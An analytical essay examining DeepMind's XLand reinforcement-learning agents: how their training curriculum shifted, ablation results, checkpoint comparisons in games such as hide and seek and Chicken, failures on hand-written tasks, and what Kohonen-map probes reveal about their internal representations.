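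Suppose one agent satisfies its goal after 300 steps and then stands still. It earns 600 in ordinary reward but only 1 in self reward-play. Another agent switches its goal between satisfied and unsatisfied every 50 steps, making 17 switches before the game ends and satisfying the goal for only 450 steps. The second agent does better in self reward-play, although the first does better on the actual task. This method should therefore produce agents that get some reward almost everywhere but score lower than they could.

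The results fit this expectation.

| Best agent | Participation | 10th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| After generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| After generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

From generation 3, agents trained on the ordinary reward and soon passed the earlier scores. DeepMind plots slightly different values for the final generation (94% participation and a median of 110%), but the difference is too small to affect the interpretation.

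Participation had little room to grow after generation 2. Stooke and colleagues examined the few percent of test tasks in which no agent ever scored and judged all of them impossible. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a physics bug had put the object out of reach. If 95% of the test tasks were possible, the generation 2 agent already got some reward in about 96% of those.

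The 10th percentile rose much more, by 59 points. A small part of this may come from the remaining gain in participation. When an agent gets no reward in 9% of tasks, its 10th percentile falls among the very worst of the tasks where it gets any. If that share drops to 5%, the 10th percentile moves to somewhat better tasks. But the median also rose by 33 points, and a four-point gain in participation is too small to account for that. The agents clearly became better at tasks in which they could already get some reward.

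### How the training tasks shifted

Stooke and colleagues recorded five properties of the training tasks across all five generations, using one agent from each population. From generation 3 onwards, the co-players became much stronger, the games became more competitive, and their goals had fewer options. The number of facts the agent had to change before it could get any reward also rose gradually. In generation 3, the agent trained more on worlds with a wide variety of path lengths.

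Competitiveness is the share of combinations of facts that do not reward every player, counting only combinations that reward at least one. Suppose one player wants to hold the yellow sphere and the other wants to be near the yellow pyramid. Each fact can be true or false, which makes four combinations. Three of them reward at least one player, and two of those three reward only one, so the competitiveness is two thirds. It is 0 when both players have the same goal and 1 in hide and seek.

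A task filter can produce these trends without anyone planning them. As an agent improves, it scores too highly in cooperative games and games with several options, so the filter rejects those games. Competitive games against strong opponents stay difficult for longer, so they make up a growing share of the remaining tasks.

Stooke and colleagues call the trends "purely emergent", since nobody programmed the system to favour any of these properties. That seems right for competitiveness and the number of options. The program that proposed tasks was designed to cover levels of competitiveness and numbers of options evenly, so a drift in the accepted tasks must come mainly from the filter. The label fits the co-players' strength less well, because DeepMind added a stronger agent to the pool after every generation. The supply of strong opponents therefore grew by design, although the filter determined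 how often an agent faced them.

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) found a similar progression in a later DeepMind project, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. They trained agents in an extended XLand, where touching two objects together could make them disappear and produce a third. To choose training tasks, they tried an expanded version of the 2021 filter and a method that keeps an archive of the tasks on which the agent seems to have most left to learn. Both selected simple tasks first and more complex ones later, although neither used complexity as a criterion. The move from easy to hard therefore does not depend on the details of the 2021 filter.

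This shift makes any timeline of XLand behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose an agent's hide-and-seek score jumps between 50 and 60 billion steps, while the share of highly competitive games in its training rises from 20% to 60%. The agent may have reached a point where it could learn to hide, or it may have improved because it got three times as much relevant practice. The two explanations are also linked, because the agent's progress changes which tasks it gets. The problem is milder in Capture the Flag, where the rules stayed the same.

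Researchers could test these explanations separately by recording the sequence of tasks one agent received and giving those tasks to new agents, some in the original order and others in a shuffled order. If skills appeared in the same order either way, the sequence of tasks would be an unlikely cause of that order. The XLand researchers do not report such an experiment, and its results might be hard to interpret because an agent that meets difficult tasks too early may learn very little.

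### Training without parts of the method

The researchers tested how much each part of the method contributed to performance. In the first set of experiments, agents trained from scratch with a varied pool of co-players. With the full method, participation reached 84% after 16 billion steps, which takes less than four days at DeepMind's stated speed of about 50,000 steps per second. The researchers then removed task selection, the fresh start after each switch, and finally self reward-play. Participation fell significantly as they removed these parts, and without any of them, the agent learned nothing useful.

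This supports the view that early progress depended on help from the designers. Most goals give no reward until several facts are true at once, so an agent acting at random has little to learn from.

The second set resembled generation 3. Agents trained for 20 billion steps in total, and for four billion of those they imitated a teacher trained with self reward-play. The outcome measure was the 10th percentile score.

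| Change to the full method | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Replace population-based training with eight separate agents on different settings | About 20% |
| Also replace the GOAT module with a simpler design | About another 30% |
| Keep everything else and remove task selection | About 65% |

The first two losses are cumulative, but the third comes from removing task selection alone. If the full method scores 100 and the losses are proportions, removing population-based training lowers the score to 80. Removing GOAT as well lowers it to 56, or to 50 if the second loss is a share of the original score. Removing only task selection lowers it to 35, so task selection mattered more in this setting than the other two components combined.

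Task selection caused the shift in tasks and also contributed most to learning, so the shift is harder to dismiss as a side effect. However, the experiments measured how well agents performed, not the order in which they acquired skills. An agent trained without task selection might go through the same stages more slowly.

To test whether starting a new generation helped, the researchers kept generation 4 running and compared it with generation 5 after the same amount of further training. Generation 5 did better, both on average and among the best agents. Imitation may not be the only reason, because generation 5 could also train against the best agent from generation 4.

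Bauer and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They trained an agent from scratch, then trained an otherwise identical one that began by imitating a copy of the first taken after 25 billion steps. The second agent did much better, even when they counted the first agent's training toward the second's experience. The gain shrank in later rounds of imitation. They speculate that a network can acquire poor internal representations early in training, and that a fresh network avoids them by starting with a competent teacher. The comparison does not test this explanation.

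### Which stages the designers imposed

Overall, XLand agents first learned to get some reward in almost every task and later learned to score highly. DeepMind built this order into the training. After generation 2, it changed the reward and switched the standard for copying agents from participation to the percentile scores. It also chose the teacher for the next generation by participation in the first two generations and by the 10th percentile afterwards.

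| Change during training | Did the designers impose it? |
|---|---|
| From rewarding switches to rewarding satisfied goals | Yes |
| From selecting agents by participation to selecting them by percentile scores | Yes |
| Four billion steps of imitation at the start of generations 2 to 5 | Yes |
| Stronger co-players | Partly: they enlarged the pool, and the filter selected from it |
| Changes in the task filter's settings | Partly: they chose the tests and starting values, and population-based training adjusted them |
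| More competitive games with fewer options | No, this followed from the filter and the agents' progress |
| Improvement within a generation | No, they set no schedule for particular skills |

Some of this order might have appeared anyway, because an agent has to get some reward in a task before it can get a lot. Bauer and colleagues' agents learned with neither a special reward for exploration nor population-based training in earlier generations, so a change of objective is not always necessary in this kind of environment. But their tasks lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and their agents had a different type of network and received their last reward as an input, so their success does not show that the 2021 agents could have done without the change.

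Progress within a single generation is better evidence of unplanned stages. In generation 5, the reward and the standard for selecting agents stayed the same, and the imitation phase lasted only for the first four billion steps. A new behaviour that appeared after 50 billion steps could not be a direct result of a scheduled change, although it could still reflect a change in the training tasks.

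## XLand: which behaviours appeared as training went on

The closest record of how behaviour changed within one XLand generation comes from matches between saved copies of a single agent. Stooke and colleagues saved a generation 5 agent every 10 billion steps until they had 13 checkpoints, then had every checkpoint play all 13, including itself, in three simple games. This gave 169 pairings, counting each order of the two players separately, and each pairing played 1,000 times.

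The checkpoints never trained against one another. But the later ones did practise against the generation 4 agent, among other co-players, and it was similar to the early checkpoints because the new agent had begun by imitating it.

### Why checkpoint 1 is not a beginner

The paper doesn't give the training step of checkpoint 1. It is very unlikely to be an untrained network, which would act at random, because it remained the best seeker in hide and seek for some time. If it dates from 10 billion steps, the agent had already finished its four billion steps of imitation and trained for another six billion.

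The 13 checkpoints therefore show how the behaviour of an already capable agent changed. A skill that first appeared in generation 2 could be present from checkpoint 1, so the checkpoints would not show when it arose. The Capture the Flag record starts earlier in learning, because those agents began with random networks and no teacher.

The series also stops before the end of training. On the same assumption, the last copy was saved at 130 billion steps, while DeepMind charts the agent's progress up to 152 billion. Because all 13 copies come from one agent, the experiment can't show whether other members of the population changed in the same way.

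### Hide and seek

The seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is that the seeker does not see it:

$$g_{\text{seeker}} = \text{see(me, opponent)} \qquad g_{\text{hider}} = \text{not(see(opponent, me))}$$

The seeker scores at every step when the hider is in its field of view, and the hider scores at every other step, so their two scores always add up to 900. A hider standing right behind the seeker scores as much as one behind a wall. Each pairing played once in each of 1,000 test worlds.

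Later checkpoints were generally better at both hiding and seeking, and the agent did not seem to lose old skills as it gained new ones. But the two skills did not improve at the same time. Stooke and colleagues show this with the Nash equilibrium, a choice of seeker and hider checkpoints, or mixtures of checkpoints, from which neither side would gain by switching. The hypothetical figures below are the share of the game in which the seeker sees the hider.

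| | Hider 1 | Hider 2 | Hider 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker 1 | 60% | 50% | 52% |
| Seeker 2 | 58% | 48% | 50% |
| Seeker 3 | 65% | 55% | 57% |

Of the first two checkpoints, checkpoint 1 is the better seeker and checkpoint 2 is the better hider, so only hiding has improved. Checkpoint 3 is a better seeker than either, but checkpoint 2 is still the best hider of the three.

In the real results, the equilibrium seeker stayed at checkpoint 1 for a while as the equilibrium hider kept moving to the newest checkpoint. Then the hider stayed at the same checkpoint while the seeker advanced. They alternated like this several times.

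Some of the switching could be due to chance. In the table, a gap of two percentage points is enough to keep the equilibrium seeker at checkpoint 1, but an average over 1,000 games can easily be off by a point or more. The overall improvement in both roles is more certain than the number of switches, especially because the researchers did not repeat the experiment with a second agent.

These checkpoints never met in training and hide and seek was not a training game, so the alternation can't be an arms race, in which each side improves because the other has, though it looks like one. OpenAI did explain the progress of its own hide-and-seek agents that way, but those agents trained against each other. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the skills came from other games where, for example, the agent often had to see another player who was pursuing some unrelated goal. If so, the alternation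 may reflect which kinds of task the filter was accepting at the time.

### Choosing between two spheres

The second game tests whether an agent avoids a contest it doesn't need. One player can put either of two spheres on the orange floor, while the other needs the yellow sphere on the grey floor:

$$g_1 = \text{on(purple sphere, orange floor)} \vee \text{on(yellow sphere, orange floor)}$$

$$g_2 = \text{on(yellow sphere, grey floor)}$$

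The first player can avoid conflict by taking the purple sphere. Both players start equally far from the two spheres and can see the target floors, so neither distance nor the need to explore favours one sphere over the other. The paper's main text reports 1,000 different worlds for all three games, but its appendix describes a single world for this game, in which each pairing played 1,000 times.

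When the agent played against a copy of itself, later checkpoints avoided conflict more often, but their scores stayed about the same. An early checkpoint, which did not avoid conflict, scored lower the more training its opponent had. Stooke and colleagues plot these results but don't give the numbers in the text.

Avoiding a fight brought no clear gain, perhaps because the player with two options can lose the yellow sphere and still fetch the purple one. If a lost contest wastes 60 steps, then cutting the share of games with such a contest from 60% to 30% saves an average of 18 steps per game, or 2% of the maximum score, which would be hard to see. The early copy's falling score is not good evidence that avoidance helps, since its opponents were also getting better at everything else.

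"Conflict avoidance" is partly an interpretation. Players do not see each other's goals, so the first player cannot know at the start that its opponent wants the yellow sphere. It might watch the opponent head for that sphere and choose the other. Or it might have developed a preference for purple, or for the side of the room where the purple sphere lay. Either preference would produce the same curve in a single world. Swapping the colours in both goals would separate these explanations. Testing the agent with a motionless opponent would too, because an agent that is avoiding conflict should then take the yellow sphere about as often as the purple one.

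Even an agent that responds to its opponent does not necessarily foresee a conflict. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that agents trained this way can act as if they predict what others will do. They may only have learned from many similar situations which actions led to reward.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, each player would like to dominate the other, but both get nothing if both try. Stooke and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

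| | Opponent collaborates | Opponent dominates |
|---|---|---|
| **Collaborate** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Dominate** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The 2 means that a dominating player has two options that can satisfy its goal, while a collaborating player has one. It does not mean two points, because XLand never gives more than one point per step. Dominating may be easier, but it earns no more per step. A player that can keep the collaborative option satisfied loses nothing by doing so, so the dilemma is much weaker than the payoffs suggest.

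Both players have the same goal, which joins one collaborative option and two dominating ones:

$$\begin{aligned} c &= \text{see(opponent, yellow pyramid)} \wedge \text{see(yellow cube, yellow sphere)} \\ &\quad \wedge \text{not(see(black pyramid, purple pyramid))} \\ d_1 &= \text{see(me, yellow pyramid)} \wedge \text{see(black cube, black sphere)} \\ &\quad \wedge \text{not(see(opponent, yellow pyramid))} \\ d_2 &= \text{see(me, yellow pyramid)} \wedge \text{see(purple cube, purple sphere)} \\ &\quad \wedge \text{not(see(opponent, yellow pyramid))} \end{aligned}$$

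One object "sees" another when nothing blocks the straight line between them. Apart from these conditions on objects, the available options depend on who is looking at the yellow pyramid.

| Who sees the yellow pyramid | Option open to player A | Option open to player B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Collaborate | Collaborate |
| Only A | Dominate | Collaborate |
| Only B | Collaborate | Dominate |
| Neither | None | None |

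Each pairing played one game in each of 1,000 test worlds. The agent collaborated more with a copy of itself as training went on, and dominated more when it faced a very early checkpoint. Stooke and colleagues suggest this is because collaboration needs two capable players.

The rules allow an even simpler explanation. To dominate, a player has to look at the pyramid. If both players look at it, the collaborative option is the only one left for either of them. So two skilled players who each tried to dominate could end up collaborating, as long as the objects were in the right places. A weaker player that often lost sight of the pyramid would let its opponent dominate. Both trends could therefore follow from the agent getting better at finding a pyramid and keeping it in view.

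The paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided what an agent had chosen. If they went by which option was satisfied, "collaboration" describes the outcome of the game, not necessarily what the agent was trying to do. An agent that cleared the line between the yellow cube and sphere when it could as easily have cleared the line between the black ones would be better evidence of cooperation. DeepMind is fairly cautious, saying that the agents appear more cooperative with copies of themselves, but that their intentions are difficult to pinpoint because the behaviours often look accidental, even though they occur consistently.

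### Generations 4 and 5 on hand-written tasks

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. They used several of these to compare the final agents of generations 4 and 5. They only described how the agents played, using words such as "often" and "usually", and gave no success rates.

| Task | Generation 4 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag, with cubes as flags | Reaches the opposing base but often can't find the way home; the opponent often tags it | Usually gets home with the cube |
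| Hide and seek, as hider | Moves somewhat randomly and changes direction abruptly | Moves away from the seeker, often up a ramp and to the far side of a platform |
| Hide and seek, as seeker | Finds the hider, then stands still | Keeps following the hider and rarely loses sight of it |
| King of the Hill | Holds the hilltop once there, but sometimes gets stuck in a loop on the way up | Reaches the hilltop more consistently and holds it |
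| Rock-paper-scissors with spheres | Tends to pick up a sphere at random | Takes the yellow sphere from its opponent |
| Stop Rolling | Keeps lifting the sphere and letting it drop | Throws the sphere up the slope and blocks it with its body |

Better navigation accounts for much of the difference between the generation 4 and generation 5 agents in Capture the Flag and King of the Hill. In Capture the Flag, an agent needs both cubes on its own base floor to score, so it earns nothing for reaching the opposing base if it gets lost on the way back. The generation 4 agent already knew the basic tactic. The main change in generation 5 was that the agent carried it out reliably, which fits the large rise in scores on the agents' weakest tasks.

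In Stop Rolling, the agent earns reward while the sphere is neither in its grip nor touching the bottom floor. The generation 4 agent earns reward each time the sphere briefly falls. The generation 5 agent often pins the sphere between its body and a wall, and earns reward for the rest of the game without moving. This is the clearest case of a new method replacing an old one, although the researchers do not say when in generation 5 the pinning began.

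The rock-paper-scissors result is harder to interpret. Purple beats yellow, yellow beats black, and black beats purple. The opponent in this version only tries to hold the yellow sphere, so an agent could safely earn reward by holding the purple one. Neither agent tried to get the purple sphere. The generation 5 agent took the yellow sphere and tried to keep it, which also works but makes it compete with the opponent for the sphere.

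Stooke and colleagues describe the agent as noticing what its opponent holds and countering it. Elsewhere they list a more general habit of tagging any player who holds an object that matters to the agent's own goal, whatever that player intends. A similar habit of seizing such objects would explain the theft even if the agent did not understand the cycle. The set of tasks also includes versions with an opponent that always wants the black or the purple sphere. The agent scored in both, but the paper does not describe how it played.

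At 1, 38 and 152 billion steps in generation 5, DeepMind measured the agent's scores on six hand-written tasks, including hide and seek, Capture the Flag with cubes and the yellow-sphere game. The researchers present the rising scores as evidence that general progress carries over to these tasks. The first measurement falls within the imitation phase, when the agent was learning from a competent teacher. The scores don't show which tactics the agent used.

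### Tool use and experimentation

The paper's most striking behaviours come from single games played by a trained agent. The researchers do not report whether earlier checkpoints behaved the same way, so the paper does not show when in training these behaviours appeared.

In the tool-use episode, the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, with no ramp leading up to it. The program that generated training worlds never produced this situation. The agent circles the block and starts throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab lands with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent freezes it in place with its gadget and climbs up.

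Stooke and colleagues consider two explanations for the throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have learned to disturb its surroundings whenever it doesn't know what to do. Neither involves a plan to build a ramp. Freezing the slab looks more purposeful, but the agent could have been lucky in a single episode. DeepMind shows several games in which agents reach the pyramid in different ways, which makes luck alone less likely. A count of how often the agent freezes slabs in useful and useless positions would be stronger evidence.

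The experimentation episode involves three cubes in an open room. The black and yellow cubes must each be within a metre of the purple one, but not within a metre of each other, so the purple cube has to go in the middle. The agent first pushes all three together. At around 10 seconds it looks at the result, then rearranges the cubes repeatedly until, after about 50 seconds, it happens on a correct arrangement, which it looks at and leaves in place.

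Shuffling cubes at random would eventually produce the same arrangement. It is better evidence that the agent stopped there without a reward signal to indicate success. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the agent also stops at a wrong arrangement, which the paper does not report. Alignment Newsletter nonetheless repeats the description in the title of an issue featuring the research, *Building agents that know how to experiment*.

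In a third episode, the agent is carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor when it sees a yellow sphere. It takes the pyramid to the sphere instead, which satisfies another of its goal's three options. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* argues that this switch is much less impressive than it looks, because the designers built the network to evaluate each option separately.

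A larger test supports the view that the agent's design matters. The researchers changed the agent's goal partway through 500 simple tasks, which never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well as when they also cleared its memory at the moment of the change. The researchers suggest that this flexibility comes from placing the goal-attention module after the recurrent network, which can therefore keep track of the world without information about the goal.

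### What the agent could not do

The agent earned some reward in 36 of the 42 hand-written tasks. Its average score was 585 out of 900 across all 42, or about 680 across those 36. A score above zero sometimes means little, since one task only requires the agent to stay where it starts.

In one type of failed task, the target lies across a chasm and the agent has to bridge the gap with an object, but it falls in and can't get out. The training worlds had no places the agent couldn't escape, so falling had never caused more than a detour. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent as assuming that it can't get trapped, but it may never have had a reason to treat edges as dangerous. In the task list, it managed a narrow gap and failed only at a wider one. DeepMind's later agents in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* trained on tasks that required coping with irreversible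 mistakes.

The agent also failed when it had to build several ramps to climb several floors. The task list also marks as failed a climbing task whose description mentions only one higher floor, so it is unclear how reliably the agent could build even one ramp. The LessWrong essay argues that such tasks are far outside the training worlds, and that an agent trained in some worlds that required building ramps would probably have solved them easily.

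The remaining failures include three tasks in which the agent has to get another player to a particular place. In two of them, the other player follows the agent everywhere, so the agent only has to walk to the target floor and wait. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent can't manipulate the other player because it lacks theory of mind, an understanding of what others want and intend. A lack of practice could also explain the failures, since the task filter would have rejected most tasks of this kind as too hard.

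The researchers then trained the agent on the easier of these two tasks for another 100 million steps, which took about half an hour. The agent learned to lead its follower to the floor consistently. Walking to the right floor is enough to earn the reward, so this does not show that the agent had acquired a theory of mind.

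## XLand: what the trained agent represents

Stooke and colleagues examined the internal state of an XLand agent only after training, so their analysis can't show when any fact became decodable. They looked for ten properties, such as whether the agent is holding an object or earning reward, in three parts of its network. These parts receive different information, which helps explain where each property comes from.

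### The parts of the network

The agent's recurrent network is an LSTM with two layers of 256 units. It receives the processed picture and readings about any object the agent is holding, but not the goal. A separate module, the goal embedding, converts the goal into 256 numbers. It encodes each relation, such as "the black cube is near the purple cube", then combines relations into options and options into a goal.

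A small network called the relation predictor takes the LSTM's output and the code for one relation from the goal, and estimates the probability *p* that the relation is true at that moment. The training procedure compared this estimate with the right answer φ (1 for true, 0 for false) and reduced the error

$$-\left[\varphi \log p + (1-\varphi)\log(1-p)\right]$$

If the relation is true, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and one of 0.1 gives 2.30. Training to reduce this loss also adjusted the LSTM, which favoured retaining information that helps predict which relations hold.

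The goal-attention module, GOAT, brings everything together. It arranges the LSTM's output as a table with 32 rows, and uses the goal embedding and the predicted relations to decide how much weight each row gets. It does this for the whole goal and for each option separately, and estimates the future reward *v* of each. It then mixes the results with weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{v_i/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/0.1}}$$

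If the estimates are 0.5 for the whole goal, 0.6 for one option and 0.2 for another, the weights are 27%, 72% and 1%. The agent's choice of action depends on this mixture.

Unlike the probes that Jaderberg and colleagues fitted to the Capture the Flag agents, the relation predictor changed the agent's network during training, and the predictor's estimates feed into the agent's choice of action. The agent can therefore use these facts, but nobody altered the estimates during play to test how much it relies on them.

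### How a Kohonen map works

A Kohonen map arranges complicated data on a flat sheet. Stooke and colleagues used a 30-by-30 grid of points, stretched into a circle. These 900 points are known as Kohonen neurons, but they are not units in the agent's network. Each has a fixed place on the sheet and its own list of numbers, as long as the internal state that the map describes. Fitting the map repeats three steps:

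1. Take an internal state from recorded play and find the Kohonen neuron whose list is closest to it.
2. Move that neuron's list slightly towards the state.
3. Move the lists of its neighbours on the sheet too, but less for more distant neighbours.

Neighbouring neurons come to represent similar internal states. The paper's formula for the third step gives more weight to distant neighbours, which contradicts its description of that step, so the fraction is probably inverted.

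The researchers fitted three maps, one each to the outputs of the LSTM, the goal embedding and GOAT. The main text says that they gathered 30,000 episodes, but the appendix says 3,000, with 60 moments from each, for a total of 180,000 states. The appendix's figure is more likely to be correct, because 3,000 times 60 is 180,000.

The fitting used no information about the ten properties. Afterwards, the researchers coloured each neuron by the share of its states in which a property was true. They predicted "true" for every neuron whose share reached a cut-off, and chose the cut-off that gave the highest balanced accuracy. The table shows this for an imaginary map with four neurons.

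| Neuron | States where the agent holds an object | Other states | Share holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 3 | 30 | 170 | 15% |
| 4 | 20 | 580 | 3% |

With a cut-off of 50%, neurons 1 and 2 count as "holding". This classification is correct for 150 of the 200 states in which the agent is holding an object (75%) and 750 of the 800 in which it isn't (94%), for a balanced accuracy of 84%. The researchers counted a property as present if its balanced accuracy was at least 80%, so holding an object would count as present.

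### What the maps contained

The table groups the ten properties and also shows whether the agent receives each one as an input. A relation is "missing" if it has to change before the agent can earn reward.

| Property | Where the researchers found it | Is it an input? |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the episode | LSTM and GOAT | No |
| Holding an object | LSTM and GOAT | Yes |
| High estimate of future reward | GOAT | No, but the network computes it from GOAT's output |
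| Earning reward now | GOAT | No |
| Earning reward, with the active option's relations predicted correctly | Well represented, but the text names no module | No |
| Every relation in the goal predicted correctly | None of the three | No |
| One relation missing; more than one missing (two properties) | Goal embedding, and less distinctly GOAT | No |
| One option in the goal; several options (two properties) | Goal embedding only | Yes |

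In its summary for a general audience, DeepMind says that the agents are aware of "the basics of their bodies and the passage of time" and understand the high-level structure of their games. The claim about bodies seems to rest on whether the agent is holding an object, which is one of its inputs. The number of options is part of the goal, so it is also an input. The claim about time is more interesting because the agent has no clock, but the test only separates the first minute of a game from the second. An agent usually searches at first and later stays near the objects it needs, so the map may reflect what the agent is doing rather than how much time has passed.

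The result for missing relations is weaker than it looks. Stooke and colleagues present it as bearing on whether the agent is aware of how many relations it still has to change. But their formulas compute the goal embedding from the goal alone, which stays the same throughout a game. One sentence in the appendix could mean that the embedding also depends on the relations' current values. If the formulas are right, the embedding can't change when the agent moves a cube into place. It can only distinguish goals in which several relations are often missing from goals in which that is impossible, such as standing near the purple cube, which never has more than one relation missing.

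A map of the goal embedding could also score well by memorising goals. The test set has 1,678 combinations of world and game, so there were probably fewer than two different goals per Kohonen neuron. If every neuron represented exactly two goals, and an experimenter labelled each goal "yes" or "no" at random, colouring the map would still give a balanced accuracy of about 75%. Scoring the maps on separate games would have revealed any memorisation, but the researchers do not mention doing this. A control with random labels, like Hewitt and Liang's, would show how far above chance a score of 80% is for each module.

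### Recognising reward

The most informative result is that the agent's internal state differs depending on whether it is earning reward, although reward is not an input. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent can use the image it receives to work out how objects are related and connect those relations to the logic of the goal.

That seems right, but the agent did not learn to do this from reinforcement learning alone. Reward depends entirely on which relations are true, and the relation predictor learned to estimate this from the correct answers. Once its estimates are accurate, the rest of the network only has to combine them. It also helped that the researchers trained a second estimate of future reward, which, unlike GOAT's, received the last reward as an input, and penalised differences between the two estimates. GOAT could reduce this penalty by inferring whether the agent had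 just earned reward.

Elapsed time could account for some of the decoding accuracy. Suppose an agent reaches its goal at a random moment in each game and stays there until the end. A rule that predicts "not earning reward" throughout the first half and "earning reward" throughout the second would have a balanced accuracy of 75%. This is below the threshold, but the map would need only a little more information to pass it. Comparing moments at the same point in different games would remove the effect.

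The researchers also display GOAT's map during individual games. In the tool-use episode, once the agent sees the pyramid beyond its makeshift ramp, its estimate of future reward rises quickly, and the map resembles the one from the end of the game in which the agent took a black pyramid to a yellow sphere. The researchers associate this pattern with the agent being "content".

The paper reports that in the game with three cubes, the agent stops moving them while its map and its estimate of future reward still look "clearly not content". This fits less well with DeepMind's summary, which says that agents experiment and stop when they recognise the correct state. The agent may have recognised the solution in a way that these displays don't capture, or it may have stopped for some other reason. This game alone doesn't show which, but the agent behaved correctly without the internal pattern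 that the researchers associate with success.

The researchers also looked for single Kohonen neurons that could identify a property, and found one for each of four properties: being in the first half of the episode, having a high estimate of future reward, earning reward, and having several relations missing. Each neuron had a balanced accuracy of over 75%, a lower threshold than the one they set for whole maps. A Kohonen neuron represents a typical pattern of activity across many units, so these neurons are not equivalent to the single neuron in the Capture the Flag agent that tracked whether a teammate had the flag. The researchers fitted the Kohonen neurons without using the properties, but did use them to choose the best of the 900 neurons for each property.

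### Does the agent ignore options it isn't pursuing?

The maps showed when the agent was earning reward and had correctly predicted the relations in the option it was pursuing. None of the three showed whether it had correctly predicted every relation in its goal, including those in other options. Stooke and colleagues infer that the agent has a "very good, but focused" understanding of the world, limited mostly to the option it is pursuing.

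These two properties can't support that comparison, because both concern whether predictions are correct, not the relations themselves. Suppose the predictor gets every relation right at 95% of moments. To pass the test, the map would have to pick out the other 5%, so the network would need to encode when its predictions are wrong. An agent that represented almost everything about its surroundings could easily fail. The property that passed is easier to decode because it can only be true when the agent is earning reward. If the predictor is usually right at those moments, decoding this property is almost the same as decoding reward. Comparing the predictor's accuracy on the active option with its accuracy on the others would test the claim directly, but the representation analysis reports neither figure.

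The agent may still have a narrow view of its surroundings, and much of this could come simply from where it points its camera. An agent carrying a pyramid towards a sphere looks at the sphere, so objects that matter to other options are often out of sight. The LSTM does not receive the goal, so it cannot directly favour the relations relevant to the goal, although the agent's movements may partly indicate what the goal is.

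A property's absence from a Kohonen map is weak evidence that the agent does not represent it. Suppose 256 units vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them also shifts by 4 when a fact is true. A linear probe could read that unit and reach an AUC above 99%, but the fact would add only 16 to an average squared distance of about 512 between two states, so the map would barely show it. The same applies to the number of options, which another method may still be able to read from GOAT's output.

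### Consistent estimates of future reward

An agent that satisfies any option satisfies its whole goal. For an ideal player, the value of the goal can therefore never be lower than the value of its best option:

$$V^*(g) \geq \max_i V^*(g_i)$$

For an ideal player, a goal with several options is worth at least as much as its best option. If one option would earn 300 points and another 500, the whole goal is worth at least 500. Stooke and colleagues checked whether the trained agent's estimates follow this rule in games with two or three options. On average, the estimates followed it about 90% of the time. If the estimates were in random order, the estimate for the whole goal would be highest only a third of the time with two options and a quarter with three.

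The researchers built GOAT around this rule and added terms to the training objective that pull the estimates towards it, so the 90% figure measures how well that training worked. It doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a network could follow the rule every time by adding a large constant to its estimate for the whole goal.

The estimates do help to explain why the agent changed course in the game with the black pyramid. Its estimate for taking the pyramid to the yellow sphere rose sharply when the sphere came into view, about 2.5 seconds after the start. Its estimate for the whole goal then rose too, and the agent changed course. Here the information seems to come before the behaviour, but within a few seconds of one game rather than over the course of training.

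### Where the other player is

None of the ten properties concerns a co-player's location, so the study doesn't show whether the agent keeps track of an opponent behind a wall. It also doesn't show whether the agent represents what the opponent is holding.

The agent did have some training on such facts, because the 212 relations include several about the opponent, such as whether the agent can see the opponent or whether the opponent is on the grey floor. The predictor learned to estimate these whenever they were part of the agent's goal. In a game where the goal is to see the opponent, the agent earns reward exactly when the opponent is in view. But the researchers pooled all kinds of games, so a high score for reward does not show that the agent recognises reward equally well when it depends on another player.

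### Comparing XLand with Capture the Flag

It would be misleading to conclude from these results that one family of agents knew more about its games than the other.

| | Capture the Flag | XLand |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 200 features, including the past and near future | Ten properties of the present |
| Training on game facts | Indirect, through predicting reward | Direct, through predicting the goal's relations |
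| Last reward as an input | Yes | No |
| Decoding method | Linear probes fitted to each fact | Maps fitted without the facts, then coloured |
| Standard for success | "Sufficient" accuracy, with no number | Balanced accuracy of at least 80% |
| When tested | At several points in training | After training |

Balanced accuracy can be roughly converted to AUC. If a decoder's scores for true and false cases follow bell curves of equal width, a balanced accuracy of 80% corresponds to an AUC of about 88%. With 88% as the threshold, "both flags are stray" would count as present in the FTW agent (91%) but not in the self-play agent (70%). The methods still differ, because a linear probe is trained to detect one particular fact, while a Kohonen map mainly reflects whatever varies most.

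### Later agents

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), the successor to the 2021 agents. AdA can attempt the same task several times in a row. Its network's weights stay fixed and the world resets between attempts, but its memory carries over. The paper's main text reports scores but does not analyse what the agent's internal state encodes.

Some of its experiments do show that information in AdA's memory affects how it plays. AdA scored higher on over 80% of the test tasks when it had more attempts, which it could do only by retaining something from the earlier ones. In one task, the agent has to hold a black cube that does not exist at the start. It can create the cube by bringing the right pair of objects together, but combining the wrong pair destroys objects it needs. AdA tries different combinations in its first attempts and goes to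 the right objects more efficiently in later ones.

In another experiment, a more specialised version of AdA controlled the player for the first attempt while AdA received the observations. When AdA took over, it scored higher than it did without the demonstration, though not as high as the demonstrator. The demonstration changed what was in AdA's memory, and its behaviour changed as a result. This is better evidence than a probe can give that AdA uses the information in its memory, but a demonstration contains many facts, and the experiment does not identify which ones mattered.

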